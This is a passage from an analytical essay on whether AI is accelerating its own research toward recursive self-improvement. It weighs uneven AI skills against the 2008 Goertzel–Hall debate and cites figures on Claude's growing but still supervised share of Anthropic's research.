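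Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly as better models speed up research further, and that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But by her own calculation, the gain in labour has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

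### Strong in some skills and weak in others

Today's AI systems are much better at some tasks than at others. One model can speed up training code far more than a skilled engineer would in a day and then propose a test that no researcher wants. The 2008 debate often treated the threshold for improving AI as a single level of intelligence. Goertzel wanted an AI to match a highly intelligent person first, and Hall suspected that programming well took the full range of human abilities. Goertzel's critics were right in 2010 that a system could be far ahead of any adult in programming while lagging behind in other ways.

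AI has improved fastest at coding and mathematics because a computer can check the results. The skills that AI lacks are therefore largely those that a self-improving AI would find hardest to test in its successors.

An AI can be very useful in research without being able to do everything, as long as people do the work it does badly. Its strongest skills then largely determine how much it speeds up the research. A seed AI would have to do all the work itself, so its weakest necessary skill could halt the process. AI could therefore start improving AI well below the level that Goertzel required, though his claim may still be about right for an AI that has to work alone.

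How much the missing skills matter also depends on how research progresses. Anthropic argues that big new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI is already good at much of that. But if a researcher now spends 5% of her time choosing directions and AI did the rest of her work instantly, she would have to choose twenty times as many directions, just as well. Anthropic's staff already have more new ideas and projects than they can pursue.

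Some people expect AI to acquire the remaining skills soon. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Claude's share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but it measures work done under supervision, where a supervisor can step in when Claude's judgement fails. By August, Anthropic had found no part of its research where Claude could work without supervision.
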